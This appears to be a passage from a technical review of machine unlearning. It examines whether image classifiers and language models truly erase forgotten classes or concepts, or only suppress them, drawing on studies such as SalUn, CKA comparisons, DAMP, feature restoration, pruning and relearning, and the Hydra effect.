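On CIFAR-10, $J_{\text{other}}$ was 0.397 and the index was 0.096; on CIFAR-100, the index was 0.107. Habbati and colleagues describe the selections as highly overlapping and only weakly specific to the class. The formula supports nearly the opposite reading, because identical selections would score 1 on the index and unrelated ones 0. With a $J$ of 0.397, two classes share 57% of their selected weights, compared with 50% expected by chance.

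A low overlap could also come from noise in the gradients, so it does not prove that the selections are specific to a class. Selections made from the same forgotten images with scrambled labels had a $J$ of 0.674, so the selections depend a good deal on the images. One could separate the effect of the class from that of the particular images by selecting weights once from each half of the cat photos and checking whether those two selections overlap more than selections for cats and trucks do.

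In a second, more informative experiment, Habbati and colleagues applied the same random-label training to the weights SalUn selects, to a random half of the weights, and to all weights, using ten classes per dataset and three random seeds. They then trained linear probes and classified forgotten-class images by the nearest class centre, using only five labelled images to find the forgotten class's centre. Forget accuracy was 0% in all three versions.

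| Weights updated | Nearest centre, CIFAR-10 (%) | Nearest centre, CIFAR-100 (%) | Probe, CIFAR-10 (%) | Probe, CIFAR-100 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SalUn's selection | 93.2 | 25.5 | 98.0 | 92.5 |
| Random half | 93.9 | 26.7 | 98.0 | 92.9 |
| All | 93.6 | 27.4 | 97.9 | 93.1 |
| None (retrained model) | 41.5 | 25.5 | 91.8 | 87.4 |

Choosing the weights by gradient made no measurable difference to what remained in the features. In a smaller test on three classes, varying the share of selected weights from 10% to 70% gave SalUn no consistent advantage. So even if some weights are specific to a class, SalUn can suppress the class without selecting them, and the class remains in the features even when they are selected.

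This result may not extend to SSD, which compares each weight's importance for the forgotten class with its importance for all the data. Habbati and colleagues tried a selection based on a similar contrast and found it hardly more specific, but they tested only one class and one seed.

### Forgetting with the last layers frozen

To test whether forgetting requires changes in the late layers, Habbati and colleagues froze group 4 and the head and trained only the earlier layers, which hold about a quarter of the weights. Forget accuracy still fell to between 0% and 4% in all 60 runs. A probe recognised 96.8% of the forgotten class on CIFAR-10 and 92.2% on CIFAR-100, about five points more than in the retrained models.

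The parameters that block a class can therefore lie far from the head. These models still had their original head and group 4, so restoring those late weights could not have brought the class back. Someone who restored only the head would wrongly conclude that the method had removed the class.

The choice of layers did affect one measurement. On CIFAR-100, the nearest-centre test recognised 59.0% of forgotten-class images after early-layer training, but only 25.5% after SalUn, the same as after retraining. The linear probe scores were almost equal (92.2% and 92.5%). Updating the late layers scatters the class enough to lower the nearest-centre score to the retrained level, but a linear classifier can still pick the class out.

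### Comparing features with CKA

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) measures how similarly two networks arrange the same images. Let $X$ and $Y$ hold the two networks' features, with one row per image, after subtracting each feature's average over the images. In its linear form,

$$\text{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\|X^\top Y\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F}$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. CKA is 1 if both networks place the images in the same pattern, and close to 0 if the patterns are unrelated. Reordering or rotating the features, or multiplying them all by a constant, leaves CKA unchanged, so it can compare an unlearned model with one retrained from scratch. For the same reason it cannot detect information moving from one feature to another if the overall pattern stays the same.

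Habbati and colleagues computed CKA between the original and unlearned models on 200 images of the forgotten class. Groups 1 to 3 remained very similar to the original, and most of the change appeared in group 4. This is partly expected, because a late layer's features reflect changes in every layer before it.

On CIFAR-10, the average CKA similarity to the original model at group 4 was about 0.62 after SalUn and 0.12 after retraining. On CIFAR-100, it was about 0.42 after SalUn and 0.52 after retraining. SalUn therefore changed the CIFAR-100 features more than retraining did, yet the probe recognised the class better after SalUn, so a large change in a layer does not show that the layer has lost its information about the class.

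The choice of images also limits this comparison. Subtracting the average from a set that contains only cats removes the cat cluster's overall position. If unlearning moved every cat photo's features by the same amount, CKA on those photos would still be 1, even if the head now labelled them all as dogs.

### A hundred ImageNet classes

Kim, Cha and Kim (2025), in *Are We Truly Forgetting?*, applied CKA to a much larger task. They used nine unlearning methods to remove 100 random classes from a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes, then compared the models' features on three other image collections: Office-Home (everyday objects), CUB (200 bird species) and DomainNet (objects in photographs, paintings and drawings). The features of all nine unlearned models were more similar to the original model's than to the retrained model's.

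The table gives some of their results in percent. Pseudo-labelling trains the model to assign each forgotten image to the remaining class to which the original model gives the highest probability. DUCK moves the features of forgotten images towards the nearest centre of another class.

| Model | Retain accuracy | Forget accuracy | CKA with retrained, Office-Home | CKA with retrained, CUB | CKA with retrained, DomainNet |
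|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.5 | 76.1 | 89.8 | 82.1 | 81.8 |
| Retain-only fine-tuning | 76.0 | 10.5 | 87.6 | 79.0 | 79.9 |
| Pseudo-labelling | 76.9 | 1.0 | 91.6 | 84.7 | 84.5 |
| DUCK | 74.5 | 0.9 | 90.7 | 83.2 | 84.9 |
| SCRUB | 65.7 | 1.1 | 68.9 | 63.8 | 52.8 |
| Random labelling | 13.0 | 5.5 | 6.3 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| SalUn | 19.1 | 9.3 | 9.7 | 8.0 | 8.5 |

Pseudo-labelling and DUCK moved the features slightly towards the retrained model, since their similarity to it is a little higher than the original model's. Fine-tuning moved them slightly away. Random labelling and SalUn, which Kim and colleagues ran without any retained images, produced features that resembled neither the original nor the retrained model, and removed most of the network's accuracy. Low similarity to the original therefore doesn't by itself show that unlearning succeeded.

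The main comparison favours the original for a reason unrelated to forgetting, which is that an unlearned model starts from the original's weights while the retrained model starts from random ones. Even two networks trained on identical data would score below 100% if they started from different random weights. Training a second model on the original data from a new random start would show how much of the distance to the retrained model comes from chance.

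Kim and colleagues also compared ordinary unlearning with a version that changes only the last layer. The two gave similar accuracies and similar features, so Kim and colleagues conclude that current methods mainly modify the last layer. The similar accuracies show that changing the last layer is enough to produce them. The similar features add nothing new, because changing only the last layer leaves the original model's features exactly as they were.

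Kim and colleagues got stronger evidence by also removing the 100 ImageNet classes most similar to the birds in CUB. When 100 random classes are removed, related classes remain, and the network learns much the same features from those. To test the features, they labelled each bird photo with the most common species among its five nearest neighbours. Accuracy was 43.4% with the original model's features and 23.9% with the retrained model's. It was still 37.3% after pseudo-labelling and 33.6% after DUCK, although both methods had brought accuracy on the forgotten classes below 10%. In this experiment, retraining did remove something useful for recognising birds, and the unlearning methods left much of it in place. This test is also less affected by random starting weights than CKA, because it measures how useful the features are rather than how a particular network arranges them.

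### Selectivity and the projection edit

A low probe score can mean that a method removed the class or that it damaged the features in general. In *Class Unlearning via Depth-Aware Removal of Forget-Specific Directions*, Hatami and colleagues propose a score for each layer $\ell$ that subtracts one effect from the other:

$$\text{Selectivity}_\ell = \left(\text{AUC}^{\text{original}}_{\text{forget},\ell} - \text{AUC}^{\text{unlearned}}_{\text{forget},\ell}\right) - \left(\text{ACC}^{\text{original}}_{\text{retain},\ell} - \text{ACC}^{\text{unlearned}}_{\text{retain},\ell}\right)$$

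Selectivity is the drop in AUC minus the drop in ACC. AUC measures how well a linear probe separates forgotten images from retained ones, and ACC is a probe's accuracy at telling the retained classes apart. If unlearning lowers AUC from 99% to 84% and ACC from 90% to 87%, selectivity is 15 − 3 = 12 points. In a five-layer network made to forget cats and dogs, most existing methods had a selectivity near zero or below.

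A score of zero can mean that nothing changed, as after logit masking, or that removal and damage were equal, so it helps to report the two terms separately. The best score is the retrained model's rather than the highest one, and Hatami and colleagues plot it alongside the others.

Their own method, DAMP, edits the weights once without any training. At each of five stages, it does the following:

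1. It averages the features of each class to get one vector per class.
2. It subtracts from the forgotten class's vector everything that a weighted sum of the retained classes' vectors can reproduce.
3. It scales what remains to length 1. With several forgotten classes, it turns the results into perpendicular directions, which form the columns of a matrix $Q$.
4. It changes the weights $W$ of the next layer so that they respond less to those directions:

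$$W' = W(I - \alpha\, QQ^\top)$$

In this example, we edit the toy network's head and retain only the dog class. The cat vector is (3, 1, 0) and the dog vector is (1, 3, 0). The part of the cat vector along the dog vector is (0.6, 1.8, 0), which leaves a remainder of (2.4, −0.8, 0). With $\alpha = 1$, the new head removes the remainder's direction from its input. The cat photo's logits for cat and dog change from 6 and 4 to 1.2 and 2.4, so the network now classifies it as a dog. The dog photo keeps its logits of 2 and 4 because the removed direction is perpendicular to its vector. An edit can remove information only from the layers after it, so the cat photo's features entering the head are still (3, 1, 0), and a probe on them would still detect the cat.

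DAMP sets the strength from the accuracy $a_\ell$ of a probe that separates forgotten from retained images, and from the depth of the stage:

$$\alpha_\ell = \max(0,\, 2a_\ell - 1) \cdot \frac{\ell}{5}$$

An accuracy of 90% at stage 2 gives 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32, so the next layer's response to the direction shrinks by about a third. Before the last stage, $\alpha$ is always below 1, so the edit weakens the direction without deleting it. The strongest edit, at stage 5, applies to the head. Zero forget accuracy after DAMP may therefore come partly from suppression in the head.

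DAMP reached 0% forget accuracy in all the single-class settings that Hatami and colleagues report. In ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, its retain accuracy was 86.20%, compared with 85.96% after retraining. DAMP also came closer than the other methods to the retrained model's selectivity. But when it unlearned ten Tiny-ImageNet classes in the five-layer network, retain accuracy fell to 34.68%, compared with 54.69% for the retrained model.

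The method also assumes that one average vector describes a class well, which is doubtful for classes with varied images. It is less automatic than its formula suggests, because Hatami and colleagues raised $\alpha$ by hand in some runs. For a vision transformer on Tiny-ImageNet, they added 3.0 to $\alpha$ at every stage. Taken literally, that multiplies the response to the forgotten direction by between −2 and −3, which reverses and amplifies the response instead of removing it.

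### Restoring the original model's features

In their restoration experiment, Jang and colleagues tested individual layers of a vision transformer by overwriting features of the unlearned model with amplified values from the original. To get these features, they trained a sparse autoencoder to rewrite the 768 numbers in a layer's output as 768 new features, of which only 16 could be active for a CIFAR-10 image and 32 for an image from Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. They changed the features only for images of the forgotten class, so that any recovery would not come from disturbing the other classes.

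The forgotten class came back with most approximate methods. Jang and colleagues conclude that these methods suppress the class but leave its features recoverable in intermediate layers. They warn that people who share such models online may believe the information is gone. They recommend methods that change intermediate layers directly.

Jang and colleagues also ran the test on control networks, which were retrained without the class from a pretrained checkpoint, and these showed high restoration as well. They attribute this to general features from pretraining that retraining does not remove. High restoration therefore shows only that the later layers can still use features restored from the original model, not that the unlearning method failed to remove what the model learned after pretraining.

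A forgotten class may return without anyone deliberately restoring it. When Hatami and colleagues removed CIFAR-10 classes one after another with random labelling, accuracy on the newest forgotten class was 0% after the second round, but the average over both forgotten classes was 44.5%, so accuracy on the first class must have risen back to 89%. The same pattern appeared with SalUn. Either the second round undid a shallow suppression, or its training data again included the first class under its correct label. The published details are not enough to tell which.

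### Relearning a class without images

Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri (2026), in *Source-Free Class Relearning*, tried to bring a class back without giving the model any information about it. Their audit uses only the unlearned model and the name of the forgotten class:

1. Draw random feature vectors and let the head label them.
2. For each retained class, keep the vectors that the head assigns to it most confidently, with that label.
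3. For each retained class, also keep the vectors that the head assigns to it least confidently, and relabel them as the forgotten class.
4. Train only the head on these vectors, then test it on real images.

The gradient of the head explains how this can work. Suppose a random vector $s$ carries the forgotten class's label $c$. One training step changes the lead of class $c$ over a retained class $j$, on a real image with features $z$, by

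$$\eta\,\big(1 - p_c(s) + p_j(s)\big)\; s \cdot z$$

The factor in brackets is never negative, so the lead grows whenever $s$ and $z$ have a positive dot product. The random vectors only need to point, on average, to the same side as real cat features, even if they don't otherwise resemble them.

The Relearning Score (RS) combines two quantities, with accuracies between 0 and 1. $R_f$ is the rise in forget accuracy, or zero if there is none, and $R_r$ is 1 minus any loss of retain accuracy:

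$$RS = \frac{2 R_r R_f}{R_r + R_f} \qquad \Delta RS = RS_{\text{unlearned}} - RS_{\text{retrained}}$$

For SalUn on CIFAR-10, the audit raised average forget accuracy from 8.41% to 80.92% and lowered retain accuracy from 94.21% to 89.56%. This gives $R_f = 0.725$, $R_r = 0.954$ and an RS of 0.82. The retrained model has an RS of 0.49, so $\Delta RS$ is 0.33.

Dehghani and colleagues ran the same test on the retrained model for every forgotten class. The table shows ResNet-18's average forget accuracy after the audit and the highest $\Delta RS$ they report for any class. Bad Teacher trains a model to imitate an untrained network on forgotten images, and DELETE also uses distillation.

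| Model | CIFAR-10 (%) | CIFAR-100 (%) | Tiny-ImageNet (%) | Highest ΔRS, CIFAR-10 | Highest ΔRS, Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 32.72 | 46.70 | 39.40 | – | – |
| Retain-only fine-tuning | 31.98 | 33.50 | 37.80 | +0.18 | +0.14 |
| NegGrad+ | 23.07 | 69.30 | 30.60 | +0.11 | +0.09 |
| Random labelling | 71.57 | 81.90 | 49.60 | +0.58 | +0.25 |
| SCRUB | 33.18 | 75.00 | 35.80 | +0.12 | +0.28 |
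| SalUn | 80.92 | 35.70 | 22.80 | +0.55 | +0.14 |
| Bad Teacher | 96.24 | 97.10 | 44.20 | +0.77 | +0.41 |
| DELETE | 95.19 | 61.40 | 33.80 | +0.75 | +0.21 |

The highest $\Delta RS$ exaggerates how much the methods leave behind, because the largest of ten noisy differences is usually positive even if the average difference is zero. On Tiny-ImageNet, the audit recovered far less after SalUn than after retraining, yet SalUn's highest $\Delta RS$ is still +0.14. When the differences are averaged, random labelling and Bad Teacher exceed the retrained model on all three datasets, but fine-tuning exceeds it on none.

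Recovery from the retrained models also suggests that the audit may be teaching the head to label any unfamiliar image, such as a photo of a camel, as "cat". Vectors that receive uncertain predictions lie between the retained classes, and unfamiliar images may end up there too. This would make Bad Teacher especially easy to reverse, because it trains the model to be uncertain about forgotten images. Running the audited model on photos from a class that no model had seen would test this explanation.

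The audit is less reliable when several classes are forgotten, because nothing indicates which uncertain vectors belong to which class. When five CIFAR-100 classes were missing, the audit recovered 0% after both retraining and DELETE. An attack that used five real images per class recovered 8.2% after retraining but 39.0% after DELETE. Dehghani and colleagues therefore warn that a failed recovery does not prove erasure.

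### A changed layer, a readable class and a recovered class

The measurements answer different questions about a layer:

| Measurement | What it can locate | Result for the retrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient energy | Parts of the network where the update is largest | Not tested; retained images give the same pattern |
| CKA | Layers whose features have changed | Group 4 changes more than after SalUn on CIFAR-10, less on CIFAR-100 |
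| Selectivity | Layers where a linear probe still separates the class | Serves as the reference |
| Freezing layers | Layers whose weights need not change for forgetting | Probe scores about five points lower |
| Restoring features | Later layers that can still use the class's features | High restoration after pretraining |
| Source-free relearning | Class structure in the last shared layer | Average recovery of 33% to 47% |

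None of these experiments shows information arriving in a layer that did not hold it before, and for the features, there is reason to expect that none could. Each group of layers in a ResNet computes its output only from the output of the previous group, so if the original network recognises cats, every earlier group must already carry enough information to identify them. Unlearning can make that information easier or harder to read at a given layer, or express it through different features. A negative AUC term in the selectivity score would indicate a layer where the class had become easier to read, but the published scores combine that term with damage to the retained classes.

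Information may still move between features of the same layer, and the frozen-layer experiment comes closest to showing this. The original head no longer recognised the forgotten class from the unlearned model's features, although it still worked for the retained classes, and a new probe recognised 96.8% of the forgotten class on CIFAR-10. Relocation would produce this pattern, but so would a second copy of the information that was already in the original features and that the head did not use. To distinguish the two, one could remove every direction that the original head uses from both models' features, then check whether a probe on the remainder recognises the forgotten class only in the unlearned model.

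## Whether removed concepts move to other neurons in language models

Pruning tests relocation more directly than the experiments on image classifiers did. If an experimenter disables the neurons that carry a concept and the model later recognises the concept again, other neurons must be carrying it. Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) ran this test on language models in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*.

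A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and keeps a vector for each. Its attention layers add information from other tokens to each vector, and its MLP layers process each vector separately and add the result to it. In most models, a final matrix then turns the vector into a logit, or score, for every token in the vocabulary, and the model uses these logits to predict the next token.

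### Pruning a concept and retraining

Lo and colleagues fine-tuned three small models (DistilBERT, DistilGPT2 and GPT-2) to find the names of people, places, organisations and other entities in news text. They then removed the concept of place names in four steps:

1. For each neuron, they measured the difference between its average activation on place names and on other words.
2. They ranked all neurons by this difference and set the weights of the top half to zero.
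3. They retrained the model on the same task for up to eight epochs. The training data still contained thousands of labelled place names.
4. They ranked the neurons again to see which ones now responded to place names.

A neuron's saliency is its position in this ranking, scaled so that the top 100 neurons score 1. The table gives the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, for names of all kinds:

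| Model | Neurons pruned | Before | After pruning | After 2 epochs | After 8 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | Most salient half | 0.937 | 0.034 | 0.915 | 0.928 |
| DistilGPT2 | Most salient half | 0.434 | 0.385 | 0.454 | 0.507 |
| DistilGPT2 | Random half | 0.443 | 0.219 | 0.330 | 0.453 |

DistilBERT lost almost all of its ability, then regained most of it within two epochs. However, pruning half the network damaged its recognition of every kind of name, so the edit removed much more than one concept. In DistilGPT2, pruning random neurons did more harm than pruning the salient ones, so the ranking may not identify the neurons the model depends on.

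### Whether the concept moved to earlier layers

Lo and colleagues conclude that the concept moved from the last layers to earlier ones. In DistilBERT, the last layer's share of the salient neurons (those scoring above 0.5) fell from 22% to 9%, while layer 4's share rose from 14% to 20%. But pruning had removed most of the last layer, so few neurons remained there to become salient. The last column of this table estimates each layer's share of the surviving neurons from the published figures:

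| DistilBERT layer | Share of salient neurons before (%) | Share after retraining (%) | Share of surviving neurons (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.3 | 9.0 | 16 |
| 1 | 11.4 | 13.5 | 17 |
| 2 | 10.4 | 16.3 | 18 |
| 3 | 11.4 | 16.3 | 17 |
| 4 | 13.5 | 20.1 | 15 |
| 5 | 19.0 | 16.0 | 10 |
| 6 | 22.1 | 9.0 | 6 |

Among the neurons that survived pruning, the share that were salient was still highest in layers 4 to 6. Much of the apparent move therefore reflects which neurons pruning left in place.

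For DistilGPT2, the paper reports that the last layer's share of salient neurons fell from 26% to 8%, but the two columns appear to be swapped. The "retrained" percentages correspond to 2,700 salient neurons, about half of the full network, while the "base" percentages correspond to 1,300, about half of the neurons left after pruning. The "retrained" column also nearly matches the original model in the random-pruning experiment, where the last layer's share was 7%. If the columns are swapped back, the last layer's share rose from 8% to 26%, much as it did after random pruning (7% to 28%). In GPT-2 it rose from 1% to 11%. The experiment therefore doesn't show that concepts generally move to earlier layers.

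Saliency also cannot show whether a concept has returned, because it only ranks neurons against each other. About half of them score above 0.5 even in a model that barely responds to place names. The F1 score is the evidence that the concept returned, but the model could have learned it again from the retraining data. Testing the surviving neurons immediately after pruning would show how much of the concept they already contained.

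### Whether neurons were ready to relearn

Lo and colleagues also suggest that the neurons that pick up the concept previously responded to similar concepts. To measure this, they took the five tokens that activated a neuron most strongly before retraining and the five that did so after, averaged the word vectors in each set, and computed the cosine similarity of the two averages. One DistilBERT neuron originally responded to words including "Bronze" and "Egyptian". After eight epochs it still responded to them, but it responded most strongly to "Maltese" and "Malaysian".

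The general pattern is less clear. In DistilGPT2, most neurons had a similarity above 0.5 whether or not they had relearned the concept. When Lo and colleagues removed people's names from DistilBERT, the last two layers had the highest average saliency after retraining, but their average similarities were only 0.11 and 0.04. Lo and colleagues warn against inferring a definite link between similarity and relearning.

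### Later studies of relearning

A model can relearn a concept in its original components, rather than new ones, if the originals still work. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) trained a model on corrupted data, then retrained it on correct data for a task that requires choosing a larger number. After three epochs, the attention heads that originally performed the task had resumed their roles, as had an MLP layer. Unlike pruning, the corruption left all of these parts available for retraining.

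*Lost but not erased* (2026) trained speech models on German and then on another language until they appeared to have lost their German. When German returned to the training data, they reached 70% accuracy in 14.3% fewer steps than models that had never been trained on it, a control that the pruning experiment lacked. Replacing the earliest layers reduced this advantage most. Relearning therefore relied partly on traces that had stayed in place, although it still required most of the training.

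Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, tried to measure movement during ordinary fine-tuning. For each connection between parts of a model, they measured its effect $I$ on the output by replacing the signal it carried. Their Circuit Distance compares these effects before and after training:

$$CD = \sum_{\text{connections}} |I_{\text{after}} - I_{\text{before}}|$$

In two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, this distance was consistently larger for attention layers than for MLP layers. Chen and colleagues infer that skills located in attention layers move easily, while factual knowledge in MLP layers mostly stays where it is.

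A change in strength can look like a move on this measure. Suppose three connections have effects of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If the largest and smallest trade places, the distance before normalisation is 1.0. It is also 1.0 if every effect doubles and nothing moves. Comparing the rank order of the effects before and after would distinguish these cases. Chen and colleagues use rank correlations in a second score, Circuit Stability, but that score compares two samples of data in the same model, so it measures how consistent a circuit is, not whether it has moved.

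### Compensation without any training

A model can also make up for a disabled part immediately, with no change to its parameters. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this in *The Hydra Effect*, using a 7-billion-parameter model and 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played. They replaced one layer's output with that layer's output on an unrelated prompt and measured how the logit of the model's preferred answer changed.

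A layer's direct effect is what its own output adds to that logit. The total effect of disabling it also includes the response of later layers. McGrath and colleagues call this response the compensatory effect and calculate it by adding up the changes in the later layers' direct effects:

$$CE = \sum_{\text{later layers } l} \left(DE_l^{\text{disabled}} - DE_l^{\text{intact}}\right)$$

Suppose an attention layer adds 4 to the logit for "baseball". When an experimenter disables it, a later attention layer raises its contribution from 1 to 2.5, and a later MLP layer that used to subtract 2 now subtracts 0.7. These two changes give a compensatory effect of 1.5 + 1.3 = 2.8, so the logit falls by 1.2 instead of 4.

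These numbers are invented, but the proportion is realistic. In the middle layers, compensation restored about 70% of the lost logit. At layer 23 of 32, a straight-line fit between direct and compensatory effects explained 92% of the variance. Dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, could not have caused the compensation because the model was trained without it.

Only some of this compensation involves another layer taking over. In the example, the MLP layer subtracts less because there is less to counteract. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) identifies the same mechanism, along with an effect of normalisation. Before computing the logits, the model rescales the final vector to a standard size, so removing one contribution enlarges the others.

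Layers also counteract each other in undamaged models. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that in five of seven model families, a layer's output partly opposed the previous layer's output, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. When they changed the strength of the earlier layer's output, the next layer's correction changed too. Disabling a layer can therefore weaken the next layer's correction, even if no other part of the model held a spare copy of the information.

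In relocation experiments, compensation can look like the result of retraining, so experimenters should measure performance right after pruning and count only later gains as relearning. Compensation also makes a small drop in performance after pruning hard to interpret, because the disabled neurons may have been important but easy to compensate for.

### Knowledge that fine-tuning leaves in place

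Pruning forces a model to use other neurons, but most unlearning methods for language models fine-tune existing weights. Two studies from 2024 tested whether this changes the parameters that store the knowledge. They start from the formula for the output of an MLP layer:

$$o = \sum_j m_j v_j$$

The value vectors $v_j$ are fixed parameters, and the coefficients $m_j$, which depend on the text, determine how strongly each vector contributes. Multiplying a value vector by the model's final matrix shows which tokens the vector promotes. For example, one vector in LLaMA 2 promotes "Harry", "Pot", "Hog" and "wand".

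In *Intrinsic Evaluation of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, Hong, Yu and colleagues (2024) collected 285 such concept vectors from the open models LLaMA 2 and OLMo. They kept a vector only if adding noise to it disrupted answers about its concept but not about other concepts. After unlearning, they compared each vector with its original by cosine similarity, by distance, and by the Jaccard similarity of the lists of tokens the two vectors promote. A Jaccard similarity of 0.98 means that two lists of 200 tokens share 198.

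These are results for LLaMA 2. The last two columns measure how closely the model's answers match its original ones, where 1 means identical:

| Method | Jaccard similarity | Cosine similarity | Distance | Answers about the concept | Answers about other concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient Difference | 0.988 | 0.999 | 0.005 | 0.131 | 0.235 |
| DPO | 0.983 | 0.999 | 0.008 | 0.179 | 0.263 |
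| NPO+KL | 0.980 | 0.999 | 0.007 | 0.195 | 0.298 |
| MEMIT (empty response) | 0.725 | 0.924 | 0.398 | 0.087 | 0.379 |
| Needle | 0.022 | 0.179 | 6.429 | 0.462 | 0.534 |

The first three methods fine-tune the whole model, and they left the concept vectors almost unchanged. MEMIT edits selected MLP layers directly. Needle adds noise to the concept vector and then applies unlearning training only to that vector.

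After unlearning, the concept vectors stayed in place but contributed less, which fits suppression. In a test on ten concepts, the vectors' average coefficient on related questions was 2.50 in the original LLaMA 2, 2.14 after Gradient Difference and 1.42 after DPO.

The benchmark covers only concepts with a clear, influential vector. Even for these, other parameters must contain some of the knowledge, because the answers kept a similarity of 0.462 to the originals after Needle practically destroyed the vector. Unlearning could have changed those other parameters.

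Hong, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models*, looked for the change that blocks the answers. They took models unlearned with DPO or Gradient Difference and restored different components, five neighbouring layers at a time. Their Knowledge Recovery Score compares the mean squared difference from the original model's logits with and without the restoration:

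$$KRS = 1 - \frac{\text{difference after restoration}}{\text{difference before restoration}}$$

If restoring a component reduces the difference from 4 to 1, the score is 0.75. In one version of the experiment, a restored component could influence the others. In a stricter version, the other two components kept their values from the unlearned model.

| Restored component | Best score, others free to change | Best score, others fixed |
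|---|---|---|
| Value vectors | Below 0.001 | Very small |
| Attention outputs | Above 0.3 | About 0.08 (LLaMA 2) and 0.2 (OLMo) |
| MLP coefficients in the last layers | 0.8 or more | 0.8 or more |
| Coefficients and attention outputs together | Above 0.9 | Not applicable |

The results confirm that changes to the value vectors did not cause the forgetting. They do not show that changes to the last layers' parameters caused it, because coefficients are activations, so they also reflect every change in earlier layers.

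The experiment needs a retrained control, just as the restoration tests on image classifiers do. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026) includes one in its Unlearning Depth Score, which transfers hidden states between models to test how recoverable the forgotten knowledge is.

### Whether the location of an edit matters

If particular parameters store a fact, editing those parameters should work better than editing others. *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) tested this in controlled experiments and found that it did not hold. According to the survey *SoK* (2025), updating randomly chosen regions of a model worked equally well. SalUn similarly found that in image classifiers, a random half of the weights worked as well as the selected half.

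Such tests are limited because nobody knows where a naturally trained model stores a fact. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by choosing the location in advance. They trained models on the personal details of six groups of invented people, and let each group's data update only its own 5% of the eligible weights. After unlearning three of the groups, they measured how precisely the edits targeted those groups' weights. Their measure was AUC, the chance that a weight from those groups' regions shows more sign of editing than one from elsewhere. Random editing scores 0.5.

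In the smaller model, the unlearning method SimNPO suppressed email addresses almost as well as an oracle that was given the weights to edit. But its AUC was 0.515, compared with 0.915 for the oracle. After further fine-tuning on other people's details, fewer of the deleted addresses came back in the oracle's model than in SimNPO's. For numerical details such as phone numbers, the two methods resisted recovery equally well.

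These findings are compatible with those of Lee and colleagues. Edits in many places can stop a model from giving an answer, but editing the weights that store the fact can make the forgetting last longer. This advantage may be smaller in ordinary models, where facts may be less confined to specific weights.

The same models would also allow a strict test of relocation. After unlearning with SimNPO, an experimenter could reset the chosen weights to their values from before the model learned the personal details. If further fine-tuning on other people's details still brought back the deleted addresses, other weights would have to contain them. Applying the same reset to a model before unlearning would show whether those other weights already contained the addresses.

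### How far the findings apply to image classes

The pruning results are a poor guide to most class unlearning, because pruning disables neurons while gradient methods leave them working. After its neurons are zeroed, a model can regain a lost ability only by rebuilding it in other neurons. An image classifier that only lowers its score for "cat" can keep its cat features in the same neurons.

The retraining data also differ. Lo and colleagues retrained on text with labelled place names, which directly rewarded the model for recognising them again. Retain-only fine-tuning uses no cat images, so any useful features that return must come from what cats share with dogs and other retained classes. Lo and colleagues' experiment is closer to training the classifier on cat images again after unlearning.

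Image classifiers and language models also have different output layers. Gao and colleagues could block an image class by training only the head, because each class has its own parameters there. In a language model that generates text, the output layer has one row per token and none for Harry Potter. Blocking the token "Harry" would affect every other Harry, and the model could still describe the character in other words. In the restoration experiments, the final matrix barely changed (its cosine similarity with the original exceeded 0.999), and the effect appeared in the last MLP layers. The name-finding models in the pruning experiment are closer to image classifiers, since they have outputs for each type of name.

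In a comparable test on images, an experimenter would prune the neurons most specific to cats, then retrain one copy of the network with cat images and another without them. Linear probes applied immediately after pruning would reveal any redundant representations of cats in the remaining neurons. If cats became easier to detect during retraining in the copy that saw no cat images, the cause could be general features learned from the other classes. To rule this out, the experimenter would have to apply the same pruning and retraining to a network that had never seen cats.
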